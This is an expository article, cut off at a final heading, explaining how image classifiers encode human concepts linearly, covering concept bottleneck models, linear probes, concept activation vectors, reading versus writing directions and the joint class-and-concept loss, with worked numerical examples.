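# Training image classifiers with concept labels: linear encoding of human concepts and its faithfulness

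## Concepts, labels and activations in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. People train it on many pictures, each with a class label that gives the correct category, such as "blue jay" or "severe arthritis". Some datasets also record whether each picture shows certain nameable properties, such as a blue crown or a striped wing. Such a property (a colour, part, shape or texture) is a concept, and the record of its presence or absence is a concept label. A network trained on both kinds of label learns to predict both, and researchers hope this makes the concepts easy to find among the network's internal numbers.

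Having named concepts inside a network is useful in practice. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, imagine a radiologist who grades knee x-rays with the help of a network. She may want to check whether the network detected a bone spur. If the supposed spur is only an artefact of the image, she may want to correct that finding and have the network recompute the grade. She can do neither if the network gives her only a grade. Named concepts also help with auditing, which means checking whether a network that scores well relies on the wrong features. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, cite a system that had attached the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. Testing it on more pictures of wolves in snow would never have exposed the problem.

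The idea goes back to 2009, when *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009) proposed that recognition systems should describe things as well as name them, for example by reporting a "spotty dog" or calling an unfamiliar animal hairy and four-legged. The same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, assembled over 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, described by 85 attributes. They showed that a system which predicts attributes first can recognise an animal it has no training pictures of. Networks trained directly from pixels to classes soon became more accurate than such systems, and interest in concepts returned through attempts to interpret those networks. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, searched trained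 networks for concepts they had not been trained on. They represented each concept by a concept activation vector, a direction in the network's activations, and used it to estimate, for example, how much stripes mattered to the answer "zebra". Koh and colleagues then put concepts back into training with the concept bottleneck model, which predicts the concepts first and computes the class from those predictions alone. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) observes that this is a new name for a line of work that began with the attribute systems of 2009.

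### From pixels to class scores

In the set-up of Koh and colleagues, the network receives a photograph, say of a blue jay, as a crop of 299 by 299 pixels. Each pixel consists of three numbers (for red, green and blue), so the input is a list of 268,203 numbers. Hardly any of them means anything alone. One may give the amount of blue at a point near the top edge, but we can tell whether that point is on the bird's crown or in the sky only from the surrounding pixels.

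The network transforms this list in stages, called layers. A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function (often one that turns negative results into zero) and passes the results on. The numbers that a layer produces for a given image are its activations. Together they form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per activation. An ordinary Inception-v3, the network design that Koh and colleagues adapted for birds, has 2,048 activations just before its output. A final linear layer turns them into 200 scores, one per species. To score species k, it multiplies each activation in the vector a by a weight for that species, sums the products and adds a constant, which gives w<sub>k</sub> · a + b<sub>k</sub>. The network predicts the species with the highest score.

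Training sets the weights. For each photograph, a loss measures how far the scores are from the class label, and the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This loss does not use labels for crown colour, so if the activations track crown colour, that is probably because it helps to tell species apart. Concept labels allow a second penalty, the concept loss, for predicting the wrong crown colour.

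*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) splits the network at some layer into two functions. The function g maps the image to the activations a, and the function h maps a to the output. This notation makes it easier to ask separately what can be read out of a and what h does with a.

### Linear encoding

A network encodes a concept linearly at a layer if a weighted sum of the layer's activations is above a threshold when the concept is present and below it when the concept is absent. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and four photographs produced the following values.

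| Photograph | Activations | First minus second |
|---|---|---|
| Jay, blue crown | (3, 1) | 2 |
| Same jay, brown crown | (1, 3) | −2 |
| Bunting, blue crown | (4, 2) | 2 |
| Same bunting, brown crown | (2, 4) | −2 |

The weights 1 and −1, with a threshold of 0, sort all four correctly. On a graph, the threshold is the diagonal line where the two activations are equal. The concept direction is the arrow (1, −1), at right angles to that line, and the further a point lies along the arrow, the higher the reading for "blue crown". With 2,048 activations, the line becomes a flat surface in 2,048-dimensional space, but the arithmetic is the same.

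On real data, the linear classifiers used to compute concept activation vectors typically get 80 to 95% of images right, according to Nicolson and colleagues. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim of linear encoding is well defined only for a particular network, layer, definition of the concept and set of images. In a small six-layer network that Nicolson and colleagues trained on pictures of coloured shapes, for example, colours were easy to read from the activations at every layer, while shapes and textures were harder to read at the second layer.

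### Predicting a concept, finding its direction, using it

People often confuse three similar-sounding claims about "blue crown": that the concept can be predicted from the activations, that it lies along one direction, and that the class decision depends on it.

The weakest claim is that a concept can be predicted from the activations. The predictor can be of any kind, including one that draws a curved boundary, and success shows only that the activations contain information about the concept. A powerful enough predictor would also succeed on the raw pixels.

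A weighted sum that sorts every photograph correctly is stronger evidence, but it does not show that the concept has one direction in the full sense. For that, adding the concept to an image must always shift the activations the same way. This holds in the table, where changing the crown from brown to blue shifts both birds' activations by (2, −2). Suppose instead that the jay had moved from (1, 3) to (5, 3) and the bunting from (2, 4) to (2, 0). The same rule would sort all four photographs correctly, with the same readings as before, but the two shifts would be at right angles, so no single vector would represent adding a blue crown.

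In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) studied how ten concept changes, such as from two to three or from clean to dirty, affect activations in 46 image networks. They tested each change in visually unrelated kinds of image, which for numbers were handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots. Within each kind, they paired images from before and after the change so that paired images had similar activations, then tested whether the differences in activation agreed in direction more than expected by chance. The differences did so in 99.1% of tests, but a direction found in one kind of image carried over to another in only 52.2%.

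Results varied widely around the average. The change from dog to horse transferred 99.3% of the time, and the change from dry to wet 18.3%. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that a direction transfers when the visual cue stays the same, as wrinkles do between old faces and old hands. Results also depended on how the network was trained. For the step from two to three, a network trained on class labels showed no detectable agreement in 8 of 12 comparisons between kinds of image, while CLIP, trained to match images with captions, showed some in all 12. Even weak agreement can beat chance, though, and the pairs were only approximate, since two handwritten digits never differ in their value alone. The 99.1% therefore shows that the shifts share some direction, which may be a modest part of each shift.

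The function h determines whether the class depends on the concept. In the table's example, if the score for "blue jay" is the sum of the two activations, the jay scores 4 whether its crown is blue or brown. The concept can be read off the activations and has a single direction, but it makes no difference to the class.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches like this in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes in synthetic images. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and keeps a vector of activations for each patch, along with one extra vector that collects information for the final answer. To test whether the network used an object patch's vector to count, Huang and Chang copied it from an image with two objects into the same position while the network processed an image with one, and checked whether the answer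 changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, a linear classifier could predict the count from such vectors with over 90% accuracy, but copying them did not change the answer. In the middle layers, copying them did change the answer, even though the classifier predicted the count poorly. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images on one network, which is enough to show that both kinds of mismatch can occur but not how common they are.

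### Two meanings of "faithful"

Researchers use "faithful" both for concept outputs that match the image and for explanations that match the decision. These two properties need different tests.

Detector faithfulness means that a concept output, the score a network gives for one concept, follows the presence of that concept in the image. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) show a concept bottleneck model failing at this. Given a generated picture of a blue jay with a yellow crown, the model still predicted a blue crown, along with the other standard concepts for blue jays. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, define this sense of "faithful" formally: a mapping from activations to concepts is faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true concepts, over the distribution of images in the task. Faithfulness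 by this definition therefore depends on the task's images. If every jay in them has a blue crown, a mapping that only recognises jays does as well as one that responds to the crown.

Decision faithfulness means that the class prediction depends on the encoded concept in the way described in an explanation. Nicolson and colleagues apply this standard when they compare explanations with the known influence of each concept on a network's output. The standard concerns the network's behaviour, which may differ from cause and effect in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling in the knee may accompany severe arthritis without causing it, but a network can still base its grade on the swelling. An explanation that includes this dependence is faithful even if a doctor would reject the reasoning.

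A network can have either property without the other. If the concept outputs sit on a side branch that the class scores never use, they may be excellent detectors, but editing them will not change the class, as Koh and colleagues point out. In the opposite case, the class depends on an output named "blue crown" that actually responds to blue wings. High class accuracy does not guarantee good detectors either. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the learned mapping from activations to concepts with random weights. As they added more of these meaningless "concepts", a classifier trained on them approached the accuracy of a network without a bottleneck.

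### The bird photographs and the drawn shapes

Much of the evidence about concept labels comes from CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered its 11,788 photographs from the photo site Flickr and described them in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. The photographs cover 200 species, with about 60 for most species. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered 28 questions about each bird's appearance, including its belly colour and beak shape. The possible answers make up 312 yes-or-no attributes, 15 of them for belly colour.

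The answers are noisy. Koh and colleagues note that each came from a single worker with no expertise in birds, and that workers differed on whether to call a belly red or reddish-brown. They therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets it. They then dropped attributes that remained in fewer than ten species, which left the 112 that researchers usually use.

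The vote removes noise, but it also gives every photograph the labels of its species, even if a branch hides the crown or the bird is a female or juvenile with different plumage. In these training data, the class label therefore determines all 112 concept labels. A network can get them all right by recognising the species, without using the crown at all, which is one plausible source of the error on the yellow-crowned jay. Caltech also warns on the dataset's web page that some of the photographs appear in ImageNet, the large image collection on which many networks are first trained, including the Inception-v3 network used by Koh and colleagues. A test photograph may therefore be one that the network has already trained on.

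Nicolson and colleagues built their dataset, Elements, to avoid doubt about the labels. A program draws images 256 pixels wide, each containing four objects. In the standard version, an object has one of six colours, one of five shapes, and a plain, spotted or striped texture. Size, brightness and position also vary. Because the program sets these properties, it can label every concept correctly. The classes are combinations such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and one image can belong to several of them. Because every combination has a class, a network must use colour, shape and texture to reach high accuracy. Their network reached 99.98% accuracy on held-out images, so they had good grounds for saying what a correct explanation of its decisions should contain. They can also deliberately link two concepts, for example by allowing only triangles to be red, and see how the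 concept directions change.

Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of Elements with a single object per image. They produced concept labels with Grounding DINO, a general-purpose object detector, but it often failed to detect the concepts in these drawings, which shows a limit of using them in place of photographs. They attribute the failures to the detector's training on natural images, which look little like geometric shapes on a white background.

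## Reading a concept from activations with a linear probe

Researchers test whether a trained network encodes a concept linearly by fitting a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to its activations and measuring the probe's accuracy on new images. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network at one point without changing it. Their probes predicted the network's own output classes, but they noted that other labels would work too, and later research applied the method to concepts.

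### The procedure

Take the concept "blue crown" and a network that classifies birds. A researcher freezes the network, so that its weights no longer change, and gathers photographs of birds with and without blue crowns. She runs each photograph through the network and records the activations a at one layer. Logistic regression then finds a vector of weights w, with one weight per activation, and a constant b, which together turn the activations into a probability that the crown is blue:

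p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w · a + b)</sup>)

If w · a + b is 0, p is one half, and the further the sum rises above 0, the closer p comes to 1. The loss for a photograph is −log p if the crown is blue and −log(1 − p) if it is not, so the loss is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. Fitting adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss. This is easy by the standards of machine learning, because the loss has no poor local minimum where the search could get stuck.

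The researcher then tests the probe on photographs she did not use to fit it. If half of them show a blue crown, guessing gives 50% accuracy. When the test set has unequal numbers of images with and without the concept, researchers often report the AUC, which is the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher reading than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

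Repeating this at every layer shows where in the network the concept becomes easy to read. Alain and Bengio did so with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and a network called ResNet-50. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of held-out images wrong. The error fell to 94% after the first block of layers and kept falling after almost every block, reaching 31% after the last. A layer cannot add information about the image that was missing from its input, but it can make more of that information available to a weighted sum, which is what a linear probe measures. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion and the same picture printed out as computer code. Both contain the same information, but a person could not quickly spot the lion in the code.

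The weight vector w of a concept probe is the concept activation vector that Kim and colleagues introduced. It is normal (perpendicular) to the probe's boundary, like the arrow (1, −1) in the example of the blue and brown crowns. Every point a on the boundary satisfies w · a + b = 0. If a and a′ are two such points, subtracting one equation from the other gives w · (a − a′) = 0, so w is perpendicular to any line within the boundary. Only the direction of w matters here, so researchers usually scale it to length 1.

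A concept activation vector belongs to one layer. If the next step in the network turns negative numbers into zero, adding 2 to an activation of 1 changes the result from 1 to 3, but adding 2 to an activation of −5 changes nothing, because both −5 and −3 become 0. A fixed shift in one layer can therefore have different effects in the next, depending on the image. Nicolson and colleagues found this for the concept "striped" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Probes for stripes were more than 96% accurate at every layer they tested, but they could not find a vector in one layer that had the same effect as the "striped" vector of the layer before.

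### What a high score leaves open

A probe often has far more weights than there are images to fit them to. In a space of 99 or more dimensions, a flat boundary can divide 100 points into any two groups, unless the points are arranged in a special way, such as three on one line. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) fitted probes for 148 kinds of object, such as dogs and buildings, to a late layer of a ResNet-50. Each probe was fitted to 50 images with the object and 50 without. The layer produces 2,048 numbers for each of 49 positions in the image, about 100,000 in all, and every probe sorted its 100 fitting images perfectly. That success is therefore no evidence that the layer encodes the concept. The probe's direction is also partly undetermined, because many boundaries fit equally well and different fitting algorithms find different ones. Alain and Bengio recommended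 reducing the number of activations first, for example by averaging each channel (one feature computed at every position) over the whole image.

Testing on new images solves this problem, but it doesn't rule out a probe that responds to correlates of the concept. If most images of horses also show grass, a probe that responds to grass will do well on new images too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to measure how accurate such a probe can be. They first trained an ordinary probe for a concept, such as horses, then ran it on more images without horses and collected 50 that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second probe to tell these 50 images from other images without horses. The second probe's training data contained no horses, yet probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy on the real concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

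The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. By comparison, the similarity between the probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear together, was only 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes get much of their accuracy from features that correlate with the concept. They are probably right, but the experiment may overstate the effect. They chose the 50 mistakes because the ordinary probe gave them high readings, and a probe trained to pick out such images will tend to point the same way as the ordinary probe, whatever it responds to.

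Pictures of what the probes respond to support the conclusion more directly. The "car" direction responded to roads and vegetation as well as cars. Probes for "building" often gave weight to an upper corner of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor photograph. Averaging the activations over positions made this less common, as did training the probe to respond only where the object appears.

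Some datasets make it impossible to separate a concept from its correlate. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of images in which basketballs are the only orange things. A vector fitted to them may represent "orange" just as well as "basketball". Nicolson and colleagues deliberately created such a case in a version of Elements, their dataset of drawn shapes, where red things were always triangles and triangles were always red. The vectors for the two concepts became almost identical. Even in the standard version, where colour and shape are independent, the vector for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green". Each object there can have only one colour, so the vector for "red" also partly encodes the absence of the other colours.

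### Checking a probe

To see how much of a probe's score comes from training, researchers can fit the probe again to the same network with random weights. Only the improvement over this baseline can be credited to training, and the baseline can be high. When Alain and Bengio tested a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a later layer. This happened because the probes could tell the digits apart better from random mixtures of the pixels, with negative results set to zero, than from the pixels themselves.

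Another check is to shuffle the labels randomly. If the probe still does as well on new images, its original score was luck. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) applied a permutation test, the statistical version of this idea, to probes for 112 concepts in a bird classifier. Most passed at the usual 5% level, but some at two intermediate layers did not.

But a probe that reads grass instead of horses would also pass, because grass does predict the horse labels. Control tasks, which come from research on language models, are stricter because they assign the random labels to whole groups. With birds, a researcher could pick half the species at random and label them as having an invented concept. A probe can learn this concept only by recognising the species. If it does almost as well on new photographs as the probe for "blue crown", the score for "blue crown" may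 also come from recognising species. This is a real concern for the CUB bird photographs, because Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same concept labels. A flat boundary in 2,048 dimensions can divide 200 species averages into almost any two groups.

Researchers can also fit the probe on a different set of images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, did this for 32 concepts in a scene classifier, using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The probes performed well on both, with an average AUC of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. For "rock", the AUCs were 0.93 and 0.83, and the similarity was slightly negative. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because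 of the make-up of the collections. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Whatever the reason, a high AUC is evidently not proof that the probe has found the only direction for the concept.

If a likely correlate of the concept is known in advance, the probe can be tested on images from a group where the correlate does not help. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) probed networks that recognise individual animals. One of their datasets consisted of 13 polar bears in zoos. Two of the zoos had only females, so a probe for sex could have used the enclosure in the background. They therefore refitted the probe with one zoo left out. It reached a perfect AUC on that zoo, but the zoo had only two bears, and they rightly call the result preliminary.

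### Reading and writing directions

Even with plenty of images and no correlates of the concept to exploit, a probe's vector can differ from the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) calls the probe's vector the decoding or reading direction, and the direction of movement the encoding or writing direction. They differ because of noise that affects several activations at once.

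Suppose a layer has two activations. A blue crown adds 1 to the first and does nothing to the second, so the writing direction is (1, 0). The photograph's brightness adds the same random amount to both, with mean 0 and variance 0.5. Each activation also has its own noise, with variance 0.125. All the noise follows a bell curve, and half of the photographs show a blue crown.

The obvious way to read the concept is to look at the first activation and ignore the second. But the second activation, though it contains nothing about the crown, is a measure of brightness, and subtracting some of it removes noise from the reading. If the weights are (1, −c), the variance of the noise in the reading is

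0.5(1 − c)² + 0.125(1 + c²)

The first term is what remains of the brightness and the second is the separate noise. Their sum is smallest at c = 0.8. The results below are for a threshold halfway between the two averages.

| Weights | Noise variance | Correct readings |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): ignore the second activation | 0.625 | 74% |
| (1, −1): cancel brightness completely | 0.250 | 84% |
| (1, −0.8): the best compromise | 0.225 | 85% |

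With enough photographs, logistic regression will find the direction (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees away from the writing direction. This direction is the best available detector, but it misrepresents what a blue crown does to the activations because it implies that a blue crown lowers the second activation. Adding this vector to the activations to "add a blue crown" would make a change that no crown produces.

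This is a special case of a result by Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*. They let the shared noise point in any direction (sin τ, cos τ), with variance 1, and gave each activation separate noise with variance σ². The weights with the least noise are then proportional to

(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ))

With an angle of 45 degrees and σ² = 0.125, the second weight is −0.8, as in the example. If the shared noise runs along one of the two axes, the second weight is 0, so the reading and writing directions are the same.

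Pahde and colleagues also show that differences in scale between activations can make a probe's weights misleading. Multiplying one activation by ten in every image makes the concept change it ten times as much, but a tenth of the weight then produces the same probe output. So the activation that changes most may get one of the smallest weights. Rescaling the activations before fitting the probe helps, but many researchers skip this step.

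The correction they propose is to subtract the average activations of images without the concept from the average of images with it. In the example, the averages are (1, 0) with a blue crown and (0, 0) without, and their difference is the writing direction. Brightness drops out because it is the same on average in both groups. Doumanoglou and colleagues use an older formula that starts from the probe's own readings z = w · a and estimates the writing direction as

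cov(a, z) / var(z)

that is, the covariance of each activation with the reading, divided by the variance of the reading. For the weights (1, −0.8), the covariance is 0.475 for the first activation and 0 for the second, and the variance is 0.475. The result is again (1, 0).

Their own method learns reading and writing directions in pairs, without concept labels. It groups similar activations to find reading directions, estimates the writing directions from these, and uses the network's class predictions to favour concepts that affect those predictions. It recovered the true pairs in artificial data. With real images, someone then has to work out which concept each pair represents, usually with a labelled dataset.

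Pahde and colleagues tested the difference of averages on images they had altered themselves, so that they would know the true direction. They added a printed time to some photographs of skin lesions, brightened some x-rays of children's hands, and swapped parts of computer-drawn birds. The difference in activations between each altered image and its unaltered version gave the concept's true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, and for all three kinds of image, the difference of averages was closer to this direction than the probe's vector was. The probes were better, as expected, at detecting the concept. Pahde and colleagues so recommend ordinary probes for detection and the difference of averages for anything that depends on the direction, such as Kim and colleagues' score for how sensitive a class is to a concept.

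Other studies show that the gap varies. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the two kinds of vector were surprisingly similar for their 148 objects, but they had only 100 images per probe, which may be too few for a probe to learn which noise to cancel. In a network that recognises gorillas, by contrast, Nolting and colleagues could read an animal's sex with an AUC of 0.91 using a probe but only 0.77 using the difference of averages. They take this to mean that the network's encoding of sex is more than the line between the two averages. But we would also expect a lower score from a good writing direction, as in the example above, where (1, 0) is exactly right but reads the concept worst.

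The difference of averages removes only noise that is unrelated to the concept. If horses usually stand on grass, the average horse picture contains more grass than the average picture without a horse, so the difference includes the grass. Comparing pairs of images that differ in a single feature avoids this problem, as long as the alteration changes nothing else.

### What networks encode without concept labels

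Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied what a network encodes when it learns from class labels alone. Their Trifeature images each show one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten colours and one of ten textures, in every combination, so that none of the three features predicts the others. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks to classify the images by one feature, using seven of its ten values, and then fitted probes for all three features.

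Even before training, the probes read every feature better than chance, which was about 14%. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture, and a probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer got colour right every time. Training made the feature that defined the classes easier to read, unless probe accuracy was already at its maximum. The irrelevant features became harder to read than in the untrained network but stayed above chance. A network trained on shape alone therefore still encodes some colour, much of which was there before training. How much remains may depend on the network's design. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed the later layers of AlexNet to 29 activations each, which leaves little room for irrelevant information, and they describe the effect of width as an open question, but the same pattern appeared in ResNet-50.

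They then made two features redundant, for example by giving each shape its own colour, so that either one identified the class. After training, colour was more decodable than shape when those two were paired, and shape was more decodable than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In some layers of AlexNet, the less decodable feature became harder to decode than it was before training, even though it predicted the class perfectly.

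This kind of redundancy is common in photographs of animals. These results suggest that if a bird's colour and beak shape predict its species equally well, a network trained on species will encode the colour better. In further experiments with binary strings, an easy feature sometimes suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. Even when Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to output both an easy and a hard feature, its activations closely resembled those of a network trained only on the easy one.

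The gorilla study by Nolting and colleagues is a more recent example with real photographs. It used DINOv3, a large vision transformer trained on images without labels, and a version trained further to recognise individual gorillas. The further training moved activations for pictures of the same animal closer together and those for different animals further apart, without using classes in the usual sense. The dataset has about 45,000 pictures from the wild, for which primatologists recorded sex and age. On gorillas excluded from both the further training and the probes' training, probes read sex with an AUC of 0.91 and adulthood with an AUC of 0.89. Probes could still easily read sex when trained on only one picture of each of 46 gorillas, so their success cannot have depended on memorising individuals from many pictures.

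However, probes on the original DINOv3 did about as well, so this information did not come from learning to tell gorillas apart. The further training mainly changed the directions, mostly near the output. The probe vectors for sex before and after that training had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the first layer and 0.25 in the last. Many image classifiers also start from a network trained on ImageNet, so a concept that a probe finds in one of them may well have come from that earlier training.

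The probe's labels were only male and female, but its readings for blackbacks, young males that are still maturing, fell between those for adult females and fully grown silverbacks. Experts also have trouble telling blackbacks from females, so the direction seems to follow how male an animal looks. In pictures of mothers nursing, however, the infant contributed to the "female" reading. Testing on new gorillas would not reveal this shortcut, since nursing animals are always female.

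Many researchers would see such findings as part of a larger pattern of networks developing human concepts. Freiesleben doubts the common argument that, because people use concepts to recognise things and networks now recognise things as well as people do, networks must have developed the same concepts. If the argument were right, concept labels would be at most a convenience, because good training on class labels would produce the concepts by itself.

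Freiesleben accepts part of this. Networks trained on one task are often easy to adapt to another, which would be hard to explain if they had only picked up quirks of their first dataset. The work on concept activation vectors also suggests that at least some of what networks learn matches human concepts. But good performance doesn't show that a network has learned human concepts, because there are many ways to do the same task. A network could tell sweaters from shoes by their overall shape, by details people also notice, such as laces, by fine fabric patterns people ignore, or by the background. Adversarial examples, images with small changes that mislead a network but not a person, suggest that networks do use the kind of features people ignore. In one well-known case, adding noise too faint to see makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably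 learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that more of the useful features are non-human.

Ramaswamy and colleagues give another reason for doubt. If a network recognised bathrooms by first detecting toilets and showers, it should detect those objects at least as well as it recognises bathrooms. They found that many of the concepts used to explain scene classes were harder to predict than the classes themselves, including all five concepts in one explanation of "bathroom". The comparison is not quite fair, because the concept predictors were linear probes on a network trained on ImageNet, whereas all the scene classifier's layers were trained on scenes.

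Freiesleben also sets two requirements for showing that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must affect the predictions as the concept should. Linear probes address only the first requirement. Testing the second requires intervening on the activations, as Nolting and colleagues did when they moved activations along the direction for sex and changed which gorillas the network matched. Much of Freiesleben's criticism concerns the stronger claim that single units represent single concepts, and the evidence about directions does not weaken that criticism.

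The Trifeature results fit this mixed picture better than the optimistic one. Class training reliably strengthens a concept if the class cannot be predicted without it, but may weaken the concept if other features predict the class more easily.

### Concepts that occupy regions

A linear probe can fail even when a layer encodes the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that a network's classes may be linearly separable when a concept shared by several of them is not. Their example uses tigers, zebras, lions and cows, of which only tigers and zebras have stripes. Suppose that a layer has two activations and places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A linear output layer can tell the four apart, but a linear probe for stripes would need w · a + b to be positive for both tigers and zebras. Because their points are opposite each other, adding the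 two conditions cancels w and leaves b > 0. Lions and cows require b < 0 in the same way, so no such probe exists.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region of activation space, which they call a concept activation region and which may consist of several separate clusters. To find the region, they use a classifier that compares a new image's activations with those of labelled examples. Examples with the concept count as evidence for it, those without it count as evidence against it, and the nearest examples count most. The region's boundary can curve around each cluster.

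Crabbé and van der Schaar compared such classifiers with linear probes on an Inception-v3 network trained to recognise the CUB birds, using 200 images with each concept and 200 without. The curved classifiers were clearly more accurate on new photographs, especially in later layers. They also better reflected which species have which concepts. For each species and concept, the share of photographs that fell inside the region had a correlation of 0.86 with the share that had the concept according to human labels. The sensitivity score based on concept activation vectors had a correlation of 0.52 with the human-labelled share, although that score measures the effect of a concept on the class and was not meant to estimate how common the concept is.

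Concepts may be spread out like this, which would help explain why a direction found in one kind of image often failed in another in the study by Sonthalia and colleagues. But the bird experiment does not establish this, because Crabbé and van der Schaar used the same species-wide concept labels as Koh and colleagues. In the later layers, photographs of one species tend to lie close together, so a classifier that relies on nearby examples can recognise the cluster of blue jays and answer "blue crown" without any trace of the crown in the activations. More flexible classifiers can do this more easily. The test photographs came from the same species as those used for fitting, so the higher accuracy could reflect either regions for concepts or clusters for species. Testing the classifiers on species left out of the fitting would help distinguish between these explanations.

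## Training on class labels and concept labels together

A linear probe doesn't change the network, so it can find only concepts that earlier training encoded. Researchers can also use concept labels to train the network itself, by adding the concept loss to the class loss and adjusting the network's weights to reduce both.

### The joint loss

Suppose that each training photograph has a class label and k concept labels, c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>k</sub>, each of which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The loss for the photograph is

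L = L<sub>class</sub> + λ (L<sub>1</sub> + L<sub>2</sub> + … + L<sub>k</sub>)

Here L<sub>class</sub> is the class loss, L<sub>j</sub> is the loss for concept j, and λ (lambda) is the weight the researcher chooses for the concept losses. If λ = 0, the concept labels have no effect. Koh and colleagues used this combined loss in 2020, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still uses it.

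In the simplest design, the concept head works like a set of linear probes. For each concept it has a weight vector v, and it computes the probability that the concept is present as p = σ(v · a), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). (The head usually adds a constant as well, but this makes no difference to what follows.) The loss is also the same as for a probe, and a single formula covers both values of c:

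L<sub>j</sub> = −c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p)

Unlike the fitting of a probe, training now adjusts the activations too. The gradient of the loss with respect to a is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves a the opposite way. We can find the gradient by multiplying three rates of change, with z = v · a:

- The loss changes with p at the rate (p − c) / (p(1 − p)).
- The probability p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p).
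- The gradient of z with respect to a is v.

The factor p(1 − p) cancels, and including λ gives

gradient = λ (σ(v · a) − c) v

If the concept is present, c is 1 and the bracket is negative, so training pushes the activations along +v. If it is absent, the bracket is positive and training pushes them along −v. The push is strongest when the concept output is furthest from c and shrinks as the output approaches c.

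### One update with numbers

For example, a network might receive two photographs of the same blue jay, one edited so that the crown is brown. At first it produces the activations (2, 2) for both, so the activations contain no information about the crown colour. The weights for "blue crown" are v = (1, −1), and λ and the step size are both 1.

| Photograph | p before | Push | Activations after | p after |
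|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue crown (c = 1) | 0.50 | +0.5v | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.73 |
| Brown crown (c = 0) | 0.50 | −0.5v | (1.5, 2.5) | 0.27 |

After one step, the two jays lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The next push has size only 0.27, because the outputs are now closer to the labels. Training also updates the head's weights v, with gradient λ(p − c)a. In this example, the two photographs shift v by (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so v does not change.

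Training cannot really move the activations of each photograph separately, because it changes weights that all photographs share. Suppose that a is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs x. A training step on one photograph then shifts the activations of any other photograph, whose outputs at the previous layer are x′, by

step size × λ (c − p)(x · x′) v

The shift is always along v, and it grows with the similarity of the two photographs at the previous layer. If every jay in the training set has a blue crown, training on each one shifts every photograph that resembles a jay along +v, including a later one of a jay with a yellow crown. The edited pair avoids this problem because its two shifts have opposite signs, so their sum is proportional to (x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) · x′. Whatever the pair has in common cancels, leaving only the difference in the crown.

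The class loss adds its own gradient, which is the sum of (q<sub>k</sub> − y<sub>k</sub>) w<sub>k</sub> over all species. Here w<sub>k</sub> is the class head's weight vector for species k, q<sub>k</sub> is the predicted probability of that species, and y<sub>k</sub> is 1 for the correct species and 0 for the rest. Both jays have the same class label, so the class loss pushes them in the same direction while the concept loss pushes them apart.

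### Where this makes a concept linear

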